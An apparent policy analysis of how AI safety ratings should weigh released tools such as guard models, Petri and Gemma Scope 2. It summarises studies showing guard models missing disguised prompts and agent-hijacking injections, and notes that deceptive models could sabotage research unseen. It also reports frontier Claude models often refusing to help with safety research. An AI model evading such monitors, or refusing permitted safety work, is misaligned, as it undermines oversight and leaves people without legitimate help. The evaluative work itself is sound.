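Developers usually cite benchmark scores as evidence that a guard model works, but independent tests suggest these scores can be far too high. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets that the guards' developers could have used in training, and 145 were new. The table shows how often six of the guards classified a prompt correctly.

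| Guard model | Maker | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Alibaba | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | Allen AI | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | IBM | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Google | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | IBM | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Some of these drops are less dramatic than they look. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that lets almost everything through would score much better on the public set. This explains Llama Guard 3's drop, since Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did do worse on the new prompts, catching only about a third of the harmful ones, compared with about 90% in the public set.

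Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts but can't prove it. *GuardNet* (2026) found a similar warning sign when a widely used detector of attacks on chatbots got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data.

Young wrote the new prompts to be hard to spot, which makes some of their labels disputable. In one example, a person claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to a database. An honest vendor might ask the same thing, so a guard that allows the question isn't clearly wrong. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is much too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result, though the disputable labels might explain part of it.

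*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found that one of the best balanced, PolyGuard, missed about 10% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about 9% of safe ones. When attackers disguised their prompts, PolyGuard's F1 score for judging a model's final answers fell to about 30 out of 100. Young's and *TRACE*'s results both suggest that a guard's accuracy in ordinary use is a poor predictor of its accuracy against someone trying to get past it.

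In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether guards would have caught real failures. They reviewed more than 700 reported incidents, found 68 harmful chatbot conversations documented well enough to replay, and wrote a corrected version of each. Llama Guard, together with Meta's Prompt Guard, caught 43% of the harmful conversations, IBM's Granite Guardian 50%, and Google's ShieldGemma 35%.

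Llama Guard and Prompt Guard also raised false alarms on 12 of the 68 corrected conversations, or 18%. The paper's 29% false-positive rate is actually the share of their alarms that were false. The general-purpose model GPT-4o did much better, catching 90% of the harmful conversations and flagging 7% of the corrected ones, but the researchers had given it their own list of hazards to look for.

The guards did poorly partly because more than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, and a filter without access to the facts can't recognise most false statements. Le Jeune and colleagues, who work for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing, warn against using such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark. The collection is still useful to a rater because it includes kinds of harm that tests of guard models often leave out.

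### Blocked requests and prevented harm

Even an accurate count of blocked requests would overstate the benefit, because most chatbots refuse many harmful requests without help. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models with no guard in place. According to the datasets' labels, 53% of the prompts were malicious, but only 3.7% of all the replies were harmful. Even if every harmful reply was to a malicious prompt, about 93% of the replies to malicious prompts were safe.

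That figure probably makes the models look safer than they are. Most of the malicious prompts came from collections of prompt injections, which are attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, and many injections have no dangerous purpose. A rater therefore shouldn't assume that models refuse 93% of requests for seriously harmful help.

In the same study, 6% of the exchanges WildGuard flagged were harmful when it was given only the requests, compared with 50% when it was also given the replies. A company that reports how many requests its guard blocked could therefore be counting mostly cases in which nothing bad would have happened.

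Guards also tend to miss the requests that matter most, the harmful ones that the model itself answers. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, varying only how openly they stated their aim. Google's Gemma 4 answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the least explicit ones. Karne then set four guards to each flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, and compared how well they caught the requests Gemma refused and the ones it answered.

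Among the least explicit versions of the requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those Gemma refused but only 4% of those Gemma answered. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 55% and 26%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had the smallest gap, at 63% and 55%. The guards and the model seem to share the weakness of treating blunt wording as a sign of danger. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) also found hundreds of harmful requests that each of three models answered and Llama Guard 3 let through.

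Karne's guards read only the requests, and they might have done better if they had also seen the replies. The requests were all in English and had no earlier conversation. The main result also holds for a second model, Qwen3-32B, so it isn't specific to Gemma.

A rater has no single catch rate to look up. The table compares five tests of Llama Guard, including two from *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of safety checks for AI agents. Four of the tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The fifth, by Le Jeune and colleagues, combined a Llama Guard model with Prompt Guard.

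| Test | What the guard had to catch | Caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Can Be Enforced?* | Selected violations of a content policy | 85% | 9% |
| *What Can Be Enforced?* | Hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent | 54% | 10% |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | Real chatbot failures | 43% | 18% |
| Young | Harmful prompts, mostly known jailbreaks | 22% | 3% |
| Karne | Less explicit requests that the model would answer | 4% | 1% |

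Some of the variation comes from how strict the guard is, since a guard that flags more harmless items usually catches more harmful ones too. Most of it probably comes from the content being tested. A rater should therefore use a test that resembles what the tool's users face, and be suspicious of a catch rate reported without a false-alarm rate.

### What adopters would have had otherwise

The rater also has to estimate what the adopters would have used if the company had released nothing. A simple formula covers this:

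extra requests blocked = deployments × harmful requests per deployment × (guard's catch rate − average catch rate without it)

The numbers here are invented. Suppose 1,000 businesses adopt a new guard model, each receives 10,000 harmful requests, and the guard blocks 80% of them. The gross figure, which a company would probably advertise, is 1,000 × 10,000 × 80% = 8 million blocked requests.

Now suppose that 40% of the adopters would otherwise have had no filter and 60% would have used one that catches 70%. The 400 businesses with no alternative gain the full 80%, or 3.2 million blocked requests. The other 600 gain only 10 percentage points, or 0.6 million. The counterfactual effect is 3.8 million, less than half the gross figure.

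The formula gives the same answer. Without the new guard, the average catch rate would have been 40% × 0 + 60% × 70% = 42%, so the result is 10 million × (80% − 42%) = 3.8 million. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gross figure | Counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8.0 million | 3.8 million |
| 500 deployments instead of 1,000 | 4.0 million | 1.9 million |
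| New guard catches 70% | 7.0 million | 2.8 million |
| New guard catches 60% | 6.0 million | 1.8 million |
| New guard catches 40% | 4.0 million | −0.2 million |
| New guard catches 40%, alternative catches 35% | 4.0 million | 1.9 million |

The effect is more sensitive to accuracy than to adoption. It falls by a quarter if adoption falls by a quarter, but by more than half if the catch rate falls by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, because 600 businesses have swapped a better filter for a worse one. At a catch rate of 40%, the release does more harm than good. This is a real danger if adopters choose a guard by its score on public benchmarks and then face unfamiliar attacks, although the alternative would probably do worse against those attacks too, as in the last row.

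Some adopters will keep their old filter and add the new one. They will block at least as many harmful requests as before, but the new filter may not add much. Karne tested pairs of monitors that blocked a request whenever either one flagged it. Held to the same false-alarm rate as a single monitor, none of these pairs beat the best monitor on its own.

The share of adopters who would have had no filter is hard to estimate. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which carries Netskope's branding, 11% of organisations had no AI security at all and 23% enforced it as people used AI. Pynt surveyed 250 security and engineering leaders and reported that 54% had fully deployed security for language models. Netskope and Pynt both sell security products, and neither survey covered content filters specifically.

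The surveys still give a rough range for the estimate. If only 11% of adopters would have had no filter, the counterfactual effect in the example falls to about 1.8 million. If everyone outside the 23% would have had none, it rises to about 6.4 million. People who look for a guard model are probably more careful than the average business, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth.

A rater who wants to estimate harm prevented has to allow for the chatbot's own refusals as well. The formula then becomes:

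harmful answers prevented = deployments × harmful requests per deployment × share the model would answer × (guard's catch rate on those − average catch rate on those without it)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model would answer 10% of the 10 million harmful requests, or 1 million, and that the new guard catches half of these while the alternative filter catches 40%. Without the guard, the adopters would still have blocked 60% × 40% = 24% of those 1 million requests. The guard therefore prevents 1 million × (50% − 24%) = 260,000 harmful answers, about 3% of the 8 million that the company might advertise.

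Neither formula subtracts the harm from false alarms. If each business also handled a million harmless requests and the guard flagged 1% of them, it would block 10 million harmless requests across all the businesses, more than the number of harmful requests it caught. Some blocked users would lose only a few seconds, but others may lose help with a medical or legal question. A rater should report this harm alongside the benefit, because subtracting one from the other would require deciding how many wrongly blocked requests are as bad as one dangerous answer.

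The formulas also treat every harmful answer as equally bad. Of the real incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues studied, 69% led to no change in how the business ran its chatbot, and most of the damage was to the business's reputation. But a single answer that helps someone make a biological weapon could do more harm than all the insults a guard has blocked. Separate estimates for a few categories of harm are therefore better than one combined total.

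### Evaluation and interpretability tools

The formulas suit content filters because a filter acts directly on each request. Evaluation and interpretability tools reduce risk only if someone changes a decision because of what they learn from them. The equivalent estimate for these tools would multiply the chance that a tool reveals a dangerous flaw that other methods would have missed, the chance that the developer then fixes the flaw or holds the model back, and the harm avoided. If a rater can't tell whether each of these two chances is 1% or 50%, the highest estimate will be 2,500 times the lowest.

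The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests, which relied on Anthropic's Petri, are some of the best evidence that a tool is used outside the company that made it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) describes how the institute tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI lab. The institute added its own software to Petri to imitate a real assistant's working environment.

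The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Petri therefore added to a government's knowledge of frontier models, including one that hadn't yet been released. To conclude that this reduced risk, a rater would want to know whether Anthropic changed that model as a result.

It is also unclear what the institute would have done without Petri. A team that could write its own realistic test environment could probably have built something like Petri, given enough time. Anthropic says it gave the institute a version before the public launch, so the main benefit may have been that the institute could start sooner. A rater could ask the institute, which is best placed to know, how many months of work Petri saved.

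There is less evidence that a rival uses Petri. Anthropic says it adapted its automated auditing agents for a comparison exercise with OpenAI. This suggests that the method works on another company's models, but not that OpenAI has adopted Petri for its own testing.

Citations are the usual substitute for this kind of evidence. They mislead because a paper that mentions Petri in a list of related work counts as much as one that couldn't exist without it. A rater could read a sample of 20 citing papers and record how many ran the tool. Other evidence would be more convincing:

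- A user explains what it would have done without the tool and how much longer that would have taken.
- Researchers publish a flaw that they found with the tool and show that standard tests had missed it.
- A developer reports that such a finding changed a model's training, its safeguards or its release date.
- An independent team compares the tool with a simpler method on the same task.

Comparing interpretability tools such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 with simpler methods is especially important because access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee better results. Karne tested three monitors that read Gemma's internal activity. They caught between 21% and 24% of the less explicit requests that Gemma answered, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 55% by reading the text. This result is a reason to ask for evidence that Gemma Scope 2 is useful, although the monitors were much simpler than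 that suite and don't show how well it would perform.

Guard models can also have indirect benefits that the formulas leave out. Karne later retrained Qwen3Guard on both harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness. The retrained guard caught 89% of new harmful requests that Gemma would answer, up from 24%. But it also wrongly flagged 9% of harmless questions that contained a violent word, up from 0.4%. Alibaba deserves a little credit for work like this, because an outsider could do it only with the weights the company released.

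### Severe risks that guard models can and can't reduce

A guard model can make it harder to misuse a chatbot that somebody else runs. If a business offers a capable model to the public, filtering requests and replies may stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. But even a high catch rate leaves some risk, because a determined person will try more than once. If a guard catches 80% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With a 99% catch rate, it is still about 10%. A business can reduce this risk by suspending accounts after the guard flags a few of their requests.

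A guard helps less when an AI system takes actions instead of only writing text. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* lists attempts to abuse a code interpreter, which overlap with cyber risk, among Llama Guard 4's hazard categories. But an agent can do serious damage with an instruction that contains nothing offensive, such as a command to send a file to the wrong address. This probably explains why Llama Guard 3 catches only 54% of hijacking attempts, compared with 85% of content violations.

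People who run a model themselves can leave out the guard, and some also remove the model's safety restrictions. SentinelLABS scanned 175,108 exposed machines and found at least 201 with standard instructions that do this. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could see only publicly visible instructions.

Guard models do almost nothing about several of the dangers that matter most in safety ratings. They don't stop anyone from stealing a company's weights or keep the company from using a dangerous model internally before release. They also can't show whether a model is deceiving its developers or would sabotage their research. A guard might flag a suspicious message, but a deceptive model could do damage through ordinary-looking code. Petri and Gemma Scope 2 are more relevant to these risks, though their benefits are much harder to quantify.

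## Whether credit for tools inflates the scores of companies with small alignment teams

Credit for released tools has hardly inflated any company's rank so far, mostly because the main ratings give so little of it. Meta is the most likely exception. It would not have come fourth on AI Lab Watch without its research score, which may have included some credit for tools. But it would have come fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index even without any credit for research or tools. Nobody can fully test whether credit for tools inflates the scores of companies with small alignment teams, because most companies don't say how many people they have working on alignment.

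### What a critic would have to show

The claim is that points for releasing tools give a company with little alignment research a higher rank than its handling of its own risks warrants. To show this, a critic would need to know how many people at the company work on alignment and how many points the rater gave for the releases. The critic could then subtract those points to see whether the company's rank falls.

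Removing any indicator on which a company does well will lower its score, so a fall in rank without credit for tools wouldn't by itself show that the credit had inflated the score. A critic would also have to show that the lower rank better matches how the company tests and controls its own models.

A company can also gain points without moving up the ranking. Birch, the hypothetical company with an excellent tool and little research, scored 46 with the tools indicator and 38 without it, but came second to Alder either way. Its score was higher than its research and testing would justify, but a reader who looked only at the ranking would not have been misled.

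The ideal data would include a score for every indicator and a count of alignment staff, defined the same way at every company, but no rating offers both. SaferAI publishes a score for each criterion but doesn't give credit for released tools, and the Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

### What is known about team size

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about teams that work mainly on technical safety research, such as interpretability or ways to keep AI systems under control. It asked them to separate work on current products from longer-term research and to count each technical employee only once.

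Comparable answers would have helped a lot to test the claim, but only Z.ai gave a number. It reported "10+" technical staff in a Safety Center that works on product safety, including jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes, and Google DeepMind left the question blank. The other four companies didn't return the survey.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in court that about 200 people work on safety at the company (The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). That total includes people who build guardrails, run evaluations, write rules for model behavior and carry out investigations, so the number of alignment researchers must be smaller.

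Kolter also said that other teams had taken over some of the work of OpenAI's dissolved superalignment team. A rater who tracks teams by name could therefore count that work as lost even though it continued elsewhere in the company.

In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin cite two people who said that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, which isn't the same as alignment research. In December 2025, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

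Two months later, the company lost another safety leader, Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety (Fortune, *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company*, 2026). Field, in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, reported that the company's new organisation chart showed no safety team. xAI has since advertised safety jobs, but Siddiqui and colleagues describe one that involves detecting abuse, spam and threats to children. Filling it would enlarge the safety team without adding an alignment researcher.

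The table summarises what is public about the nine companies in the index, and about Microsoft and NVIDIA.

| Company | Public information on safety staff | What the staff work on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 people, 2026 | Alignment, evaluations, guardrails, model policy, investigations |
| Z.ai | "10+" technical staff, 2026 | Product safety |
| xAI | Two or three people for most of 2025 | Preventing major misuse |
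| Anthropic | Several teams, no numbers | Alignment, interpretability, red teaming, safeguards |
| Meta | Two teams, no numbers | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment in one team, security in the other |
| Alibaba | Two teams, no numbers | Safety of the Qwen models, company security |
| Google DeepMind | No number given in the survey | Not stated in the survey |
| Microsoft, NVIDIA | No reliable figure | Unclear |
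| DeepSeek, Mistral | No reliable figure | Unclear |

The only cross-company count of safety staff is what Olson (2026), a journalist, called a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, she counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The summary warns that the count doesn't define a safety role, so it may include people who moderate content or write policy as well as alignment researchers.

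These numbers don't cover the companies needed to test the inflation claim. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the longest lists of safety publications, and xAI isn't known for releasing safety tools. A critic would most want to check Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Mistral, but no reliable public figure is available for any of them. These companies publish few papers, but their alignment teams may not be small, since a company can also do research that it doesn't publish.

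Raters can give credit for a team without knowing what it does or how big it is. In the 2026 index, reviewers slightly raised the Safety Frameworks grades of Z.ai and Alibaba because they had dedicated safety teams, though neither had published a framework. Z.ai's answer suggests it got this credit for a team that works on product safety. If the aim is to avoid overrating companies that do little alignment research, crediting such teams is at least as much of a problem as crediting a guard model.

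### Meta's rise in the Future of Life Institute's index

Meta is the best test case because it has released guard models for years and scores badly on existential safety. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave it 1.06 overall. Its score rose to 1.10 in winter 2025 and 1.32 in summer 2026, when Meta moved from sixth place to fourth. It got an F for existential safety all three times.

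Meta's grades improved in parts of the index where released tools matter little. Between the last two editions, Meta went from D to D+ in Risk Assessment, from D+ to C- in Safety Frameworks, and from D to D+ in Governance and Accountability. The Future of Life Institute highlighted a more detailed safety framework and bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. It also found that Meta had run more internal tests and commissioned more external ones.

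According to the inflation claim, the score should reflect how a company handles the risks of its own models, and these are mostly measures for doing that. For its Muse Spark model, Meta says it tests for weaknesses in thousands of scenarios before release and monitors live traffic afterwards. This is Meta's own account, but unlike a download of Llama Guard, it is evidence about how Meta treats its own model.

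Meta would have come fourth in summer even if its score had stayed at 1.10, its winter level. The two companies just above it in winter both fell, xAI from 1.17 to 0.65 and Z.ai from 1.12 to 0.88. Scores from different editions aren't perfectly comparable, because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer, but those additions have nothing to do with Meta's tools.

The grades also put an upper limit on how much Meta could have gained from releases. The institute awards an overall letter only when a company's average reaches that letter's value. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. If domain grades work the same way, Meta's F in Existential Safety means it averaged below 0.7 there. The domain is a sixth of the overall score, so everything Meta did in it added less than 0.12 points to that score.

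Released tools can also affect Current Harms, which includes watermarking and fine-tuning. Meta's D- there means an average below 1.0, or less than 0.17 points of the overall score. Even if reviewers had given Meta zero in both domains, its overall score would have been at least:

1.32 − 0.7/6 − 1.0/6 ≈ 1.04

That is still higher than Z.ai's 0.88. Credit for tools therefore can't explain Meta's fourth place unless it also influenced grades in the other four domains. A reviewer who admired Meta's openness might have graded it a little more generously in every domain, and we can't rule this out because the grades are confidential.

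The institute's list of research publications is another sign that guard models receive little credit. Meta released the first Llama Guard, along with a paper, in December 2023, but the institute lists no Meta publications for that year. It lists five for 2024, one for 2025 and three for the first five months of 2026. Unless the institute filed the Llama Guard paper under a later year, Meta's best-known safety tool added nothing to the company's publication count.

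Tools don't separate the top companies from the rest. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of its winter edition, Cumming (2025) wrote that the gap was in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. A company can't close much of that gap by releasing a guard model.

### Meta's research score on AI Lab Watch

The claim has more support in AI Lab Watch's scores, where research made up about 85% of Meta's overall score in July 2025. Removing the research category and rescaling the other weights to total 100% lowers Meta's score from 4.6% to 0.8%. Meta then drops from fourth to sixth of the seven companies, below xAI at 3.4% and Microsoft at 0.9%.

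This shows that Meta's rank depended on research, but not whether it depended on tools. Meta led xAI by about 1.7 points, and each percentage point of the research score was worth 0.14 points overall. Without credit for tools, Meta would have lost fourth place only if tools had earned it at least 12 of the 28 percentage points in its research score. AI Lab Watch (2025) doesn't show how much of that score, if any, came from tools.

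It also isn't clear that xAI deserved to rank higher. Most of its score came from sharing information about risks, where Meta scored zero. In each of the other five categories, both companies had the same score, 2% or less. Neither had shown much ability to control its own models, so their order depended on whether a reader cared more about research or information sharing.

Meta's score of 4.6% was probably far higher than its handling of its own risks justified. But the excess was small in absolute terms, and nobody would have concluded from a score of about 5% that Meta was safe.

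### Where inflation has happened and where it could

In the academic study of companies' promises to the White House, four companies earned the point for safety research for tools alone. This is the clearest case of credit for tools without evidence of research, but one point out of 30 can't inflate a score by much.

Credit for tools could inflate SaferAI's ratings very little. Without credit for the tools described in its framework, NVIDIA would have scored about 14.5% instead of 16%, still ahead of Magic at 11%. Meta has also done well under SaferAI's rules without credit for releases. Semafor reported in July 2025 that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had twice Meta's score in October 2024.

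The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't cover NVIDIA, Microsoft or IBM, so credit for tools can't inflate their scores there. It does cover Alibaba, which released Qwen3Guard. Like Meta, Alibaba got an F for existential safety, so that domain added less than 0.12 points to its score. Without those points, Alibaba would still have 0.75 or more, above xAI's 0.65.

Inflation would become a real problem if a rater made released tools a large, separate part of the score. Suppose the institute added a seventh domain for tools, with the same weight as the others. If reviewers gave Mistral an A for Shieldstral, its overall score would be:

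(6 × 0.33 + 4.0) / 7 ≈ 0.85

If DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai each got zero for tools, their scores would fall to 0.40, 0.56 and 0.75. Mistral would go from last place to at least sixth without publishing a safety framework or testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Mistral's handling of its own risks clearly wouldn't justify that rank, though the size of its alignment team would still be unknown.

### The case for crediting small teams

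A small team may do more good by building a shared tool than by doing its own alignment research. Five people are unlikely to solve a problem that much larger groups have worked on for years, but they might build a guard model that thousands of developers can use. Mistral built Shieldstral mostly from existing parts, so a small team could realistically build a similar tool.

This is a good reason to credit the company for contributing to other people's safety, but not to think that its own models are any safer. If xAI's two or three safety employees had spent 2025 building a public guard model, they would have had less time to stop people from using Grok to make cyberweapons. A rating that let the guard model make up for that neglect would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether Grok was safe.

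The conflict between helping outsiders and helping a company's own users is smaller when the company uses the tool on its own products, as Anthropic does with Petri, because the same work helps both groups. Small teams have the most to gain from such projects. A rater can reward them without treating a tool as a substitute for testing, for example by reporting separate scores for tools and testing.

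Another objection is that team size measures input rather than output. Ten excellent researchers may achieve more than 50 average ones, and a company can enlarge its safety team on paper by changing job titles. The available numbers support this objection. If OpenAI accounts for about 200 of Olson's 373 people, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have roughly 170 between them, yet those two companies have 86 entries in the Future of Life Institute's research count, compared with 28 for OpenAI.

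The comparison is crude, because the staff figures include people whom nobody would expect to publish. Still, it suggests raters shouldn't score companies on headcount. Headcount is more useful as a warning sign when results are hard to observe. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company would catch a model that was sabotaging its research, but they can reasonably doubt it if only two people are available to look.

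Supporters of credit also worry that companies will release fewer tools if raters ignore them. They may be right about tools with little commercial value, such as interpretability suites, which cost a lot to make and mainly help researchers. But the effect is probably small for guard models and testing software. NVIDIA and Microsoft have kept releasing safety tools even though the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade either company, and Mistral released Shieldstral even though it could expect to gain at most a few hundredths of a point on the institute's index.

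Companies have reasons besides ratings to release tools. Guard models make their open models easier to sell to cautious businesses, and outside developers may find faults for free. Nobody knows how many more tools companies would release if ratings gave more credit for them, so a rater can't assume that generous credit would improve safety enough to justify its drawbacks.

### The bias towards large research groups

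Ratings that leave out tools can favour companies with large research groups. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 114 of the 127 publications in the Future of Life Institute's count, or about 90%. A group of 100 researchers that publishes 20 papers gets ten times as many entries as a group of ten that publishes two, although both publish the same number of papers per researcher.

Counting papers is fair if the rater wants to measure a company's total contribution, since 20 good papers help more than two. But the count leaves out much of what a small group might do instead of writing papers, such as the years of upkeep that Garak has had since its 2024 paper. A team that spent those years writing short papers instead could collect many entries.

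Credit for research can also make a company's own precautions look better than they are. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The three companies still led on existential safety because of their research and support for outside researchers. Existential safety scores added at least 0.22 points to the overall scores of Anthropic and OpenAI, at least 0.17 to Google DeepMind's, and less than 0.12 to Meta's.

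If credit for work that helps other people inflates scores, it has inflated the leaders' scores more than Meta's. But even without the whole Existential Safety domain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still hold the top three places in the same order.

Research can be better evidence than a guard model when it concerns the company's own systems. If Anthropic publishes a way to detect deception and tests it on Claude, the paper is some evidence of how well Anthropic understands the model it sells. But many safety papers use small open models or propose general methods, and a rater can learn no more about a company's flagship model from these than from Llama Guard. A rater who doesn't count a tool because it doesn't make the company's own models safer should apply the same test to each paper.

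## Choosing a weight for tool releases

A small capped bonus is the safest way to count released tools towards an overall score. Giving tools the same weight as testing or research can put a company with little alignment research ahead of one that does at least as well in every area except tools. A separate grade for tools avoids this problem completely, but readers may ignore that grade.

### An invented example

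Suppose a rater scores two companies out of 100 in five areas. Safeguards here means protections on the company's own models.

| | Testing | Safeguards | Alignment research | Governance | Released tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company B | 50 | 45 | 15 | 45 | 90 |
| Company C | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 10 |

Without tools, the other four areas count equally and C leads by 8.75 points:

B = (50 + 45 + 15 + 45) / 4 = 38.75

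C = (50 + 50 + 45 + 45) / 4 = 47.5

The next table shows how the totals change with the treatment of tools.

| Treatment of tools | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 38.75 | 47.5 |
| Separate indicator, 20% of the total | 49 | 40 |
| Same, with tool scores cut to 30% of their value | 36.4 | 38.6 |
| A quarter of the research score | 43.4 | 45.3 |
| Bonus of at most 5 points | 43.25 | 48 |
| Separate grade outside the total | 38.75, tools 90 | 47.5, tools 10 |
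| Bonus only for companies with at least 40 in all four other areas | 38.75 | 48 |

### No credit

Leaving tools out makes sense if the rating measures how well companies control their own models. It also spares the rater from estimating what a tool is worth. SaferAI's ratings come close to leaving tools out.

The approach is less fair if the rater still credits research that mainly helps other people. If neither company's alignment research concerned its own models, and the rater dropped that area too, B would score 140/3 ≈ 46.7 and C 145/3 ≈ 48.3. C's lead would shrink from 8.75 points to 1.7.

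### A separate indicator

A separate indicator is easy to understand, and it gives companies a clear reason to release tools. If tools become a fifth equal part of the score, B takes the lead:

B = (155 + 90) / 5 = 49

C = (190 + 10) / 5 = 40

C loses 7.5 points even though its models are exactly as safe as before. To find where the order changes, call the weight of tools *w* and let the other four areas share the rest equally:

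B = 38.75 × (1 − w) + 90w

C = 47.5 × (1 − w) + 10w

The two are equal when 80w = 8.75 × (1 − w), which gives w = 8.75 / 88.75, or about 9.9%. B leads at any higher weight.

An indicator with a wide spread of scores affects the ranking more than its weight suggests. In the example, tools have a weight of only 10%, but the companies are 80 points apart on tools and never more than 30 apart on anything else. Real tool scores could easily be this uneven, because some companies have released several tools and others none.

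The rater could also reduce tool scores to reflect how much risk the tools are likely to remove compared with what users would have had anyway. If this cuts every tool score to 30% of its original value, B's falls to 27 and C's to 3. B then overtakes C only when the tool weight w exceeds about 26.7%, the solution to 24w = 8.75 × (1 − w). C therefore stays ahead when tools make up 20% of the total.

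Cutting every company's tool score by the same proportion has the same effect on the ranking as lowering the weight for tools. A 20% weight with scores cut to 30% of their value produces the same ranking as a weight of about 7% with full scores. A discount adds information only if it varies from tool to tool, for example because one guard model has many users who previously had no filter and another has hardly any users.

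The size of the discount also matters a lot. With tools at 20% of the total, B leads whenever tools keep more than about 44% of their value. Few raters could say with confidence whether a real guard model should keep 30% or 60% of its value.

### Why an average lets tools make up for weak research

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, deals with the same problem in country rankings. A composite indicator combines several measures into a single score. The handbook calls the underlying issue compensability, meaning that a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another.

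In the handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures, and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although life in the two countries would be very different.

In an average, weights work more like exchange rates between measures than ratings of their importance. When B and C's five areas count equally, one extra point on tools makes up for one point lost on alignment research. B trails C by 30 points on research and 5 on safeguards but leads by 80 on tools. This puts B 45 points ahead in total, or 9 points ahead on average across the five areas.

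Choosing equal weights is also a judgment, and the OECD points out that equal weights can hide the lack of a good reason for choosing them. A rater who adds tools as a fifth category with equal weight is claiming that a point on tools is worth as much as a point on testing, and should defend that claim.

One common remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root instead of adding them and dividing. Very low scores pull it down sharply. In the handbook's example, the uneven country drops to 2.14 while the even one stays at 6. But the geometric mean doesn't help C:

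B = (50 × 45 × 15 × 45 × 90)^(1/5) ≈ 42.4

C = (50 × 50 × 45 × 45 × 10)^(1/5) ≈ 34.7

The method lowers B's overall score for its 15 on research, but it lowers C's even more for its 10 on tools. Without tools, C would lead B by 47.4 to 35.1. B overtakes C when tools make up about 12% of the total weight, only slightly more than the 9.9% needed with an ordinary average.

The geometric mean would also give companies a bad incentive. Improving its tool score from 10 to 20 would raise C's total by about 5.2 points, while improving its research score from 45 to 55 would raise it by only 1.4. A company in C's position would do best to release a mediocre tool quickly. Worse, a company with no tools would score zero overall, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together.

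A rater who prefers the geometric mean can use it for the other four areas and add credit for tools afterwards. With a bonus of at most 5 points, C leads B by 47.9 to 39.6. B's weak research then counts heavily against it, and C isn't penalized for having few tools.

The OECD also describes methods that rule out this kind of compensation. In the simplest one, the rater counts the areas in which each company is ahead and ignores the size of the lead. C beats B on safeguards and research, B beats C on tools, and they tie on testing and governance. B could win only if tools had more weight than safeguards and research combined. If the other four areas had equal weights, tools would need more than a third of the total weight.

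That protects C well, but it treats a 5-point lead on safeguards the same as an 80-point lead on tools. With three or more companies, it can also fail to produce a ranking, because Alder might beat Birch, Birch might beat Cedar, and Cedar might beat Alder.

### A share of the research score

A rater could instead treat tools as one kind of research output. This seems natural for interpretability tools, which usually come out of research projects, and the research area as a whole doesn't gain any weight. If tools make up a quarter of the research score, the companies' research scores become:

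B = 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 90 = 33.75

C = 0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 10 = 36.25

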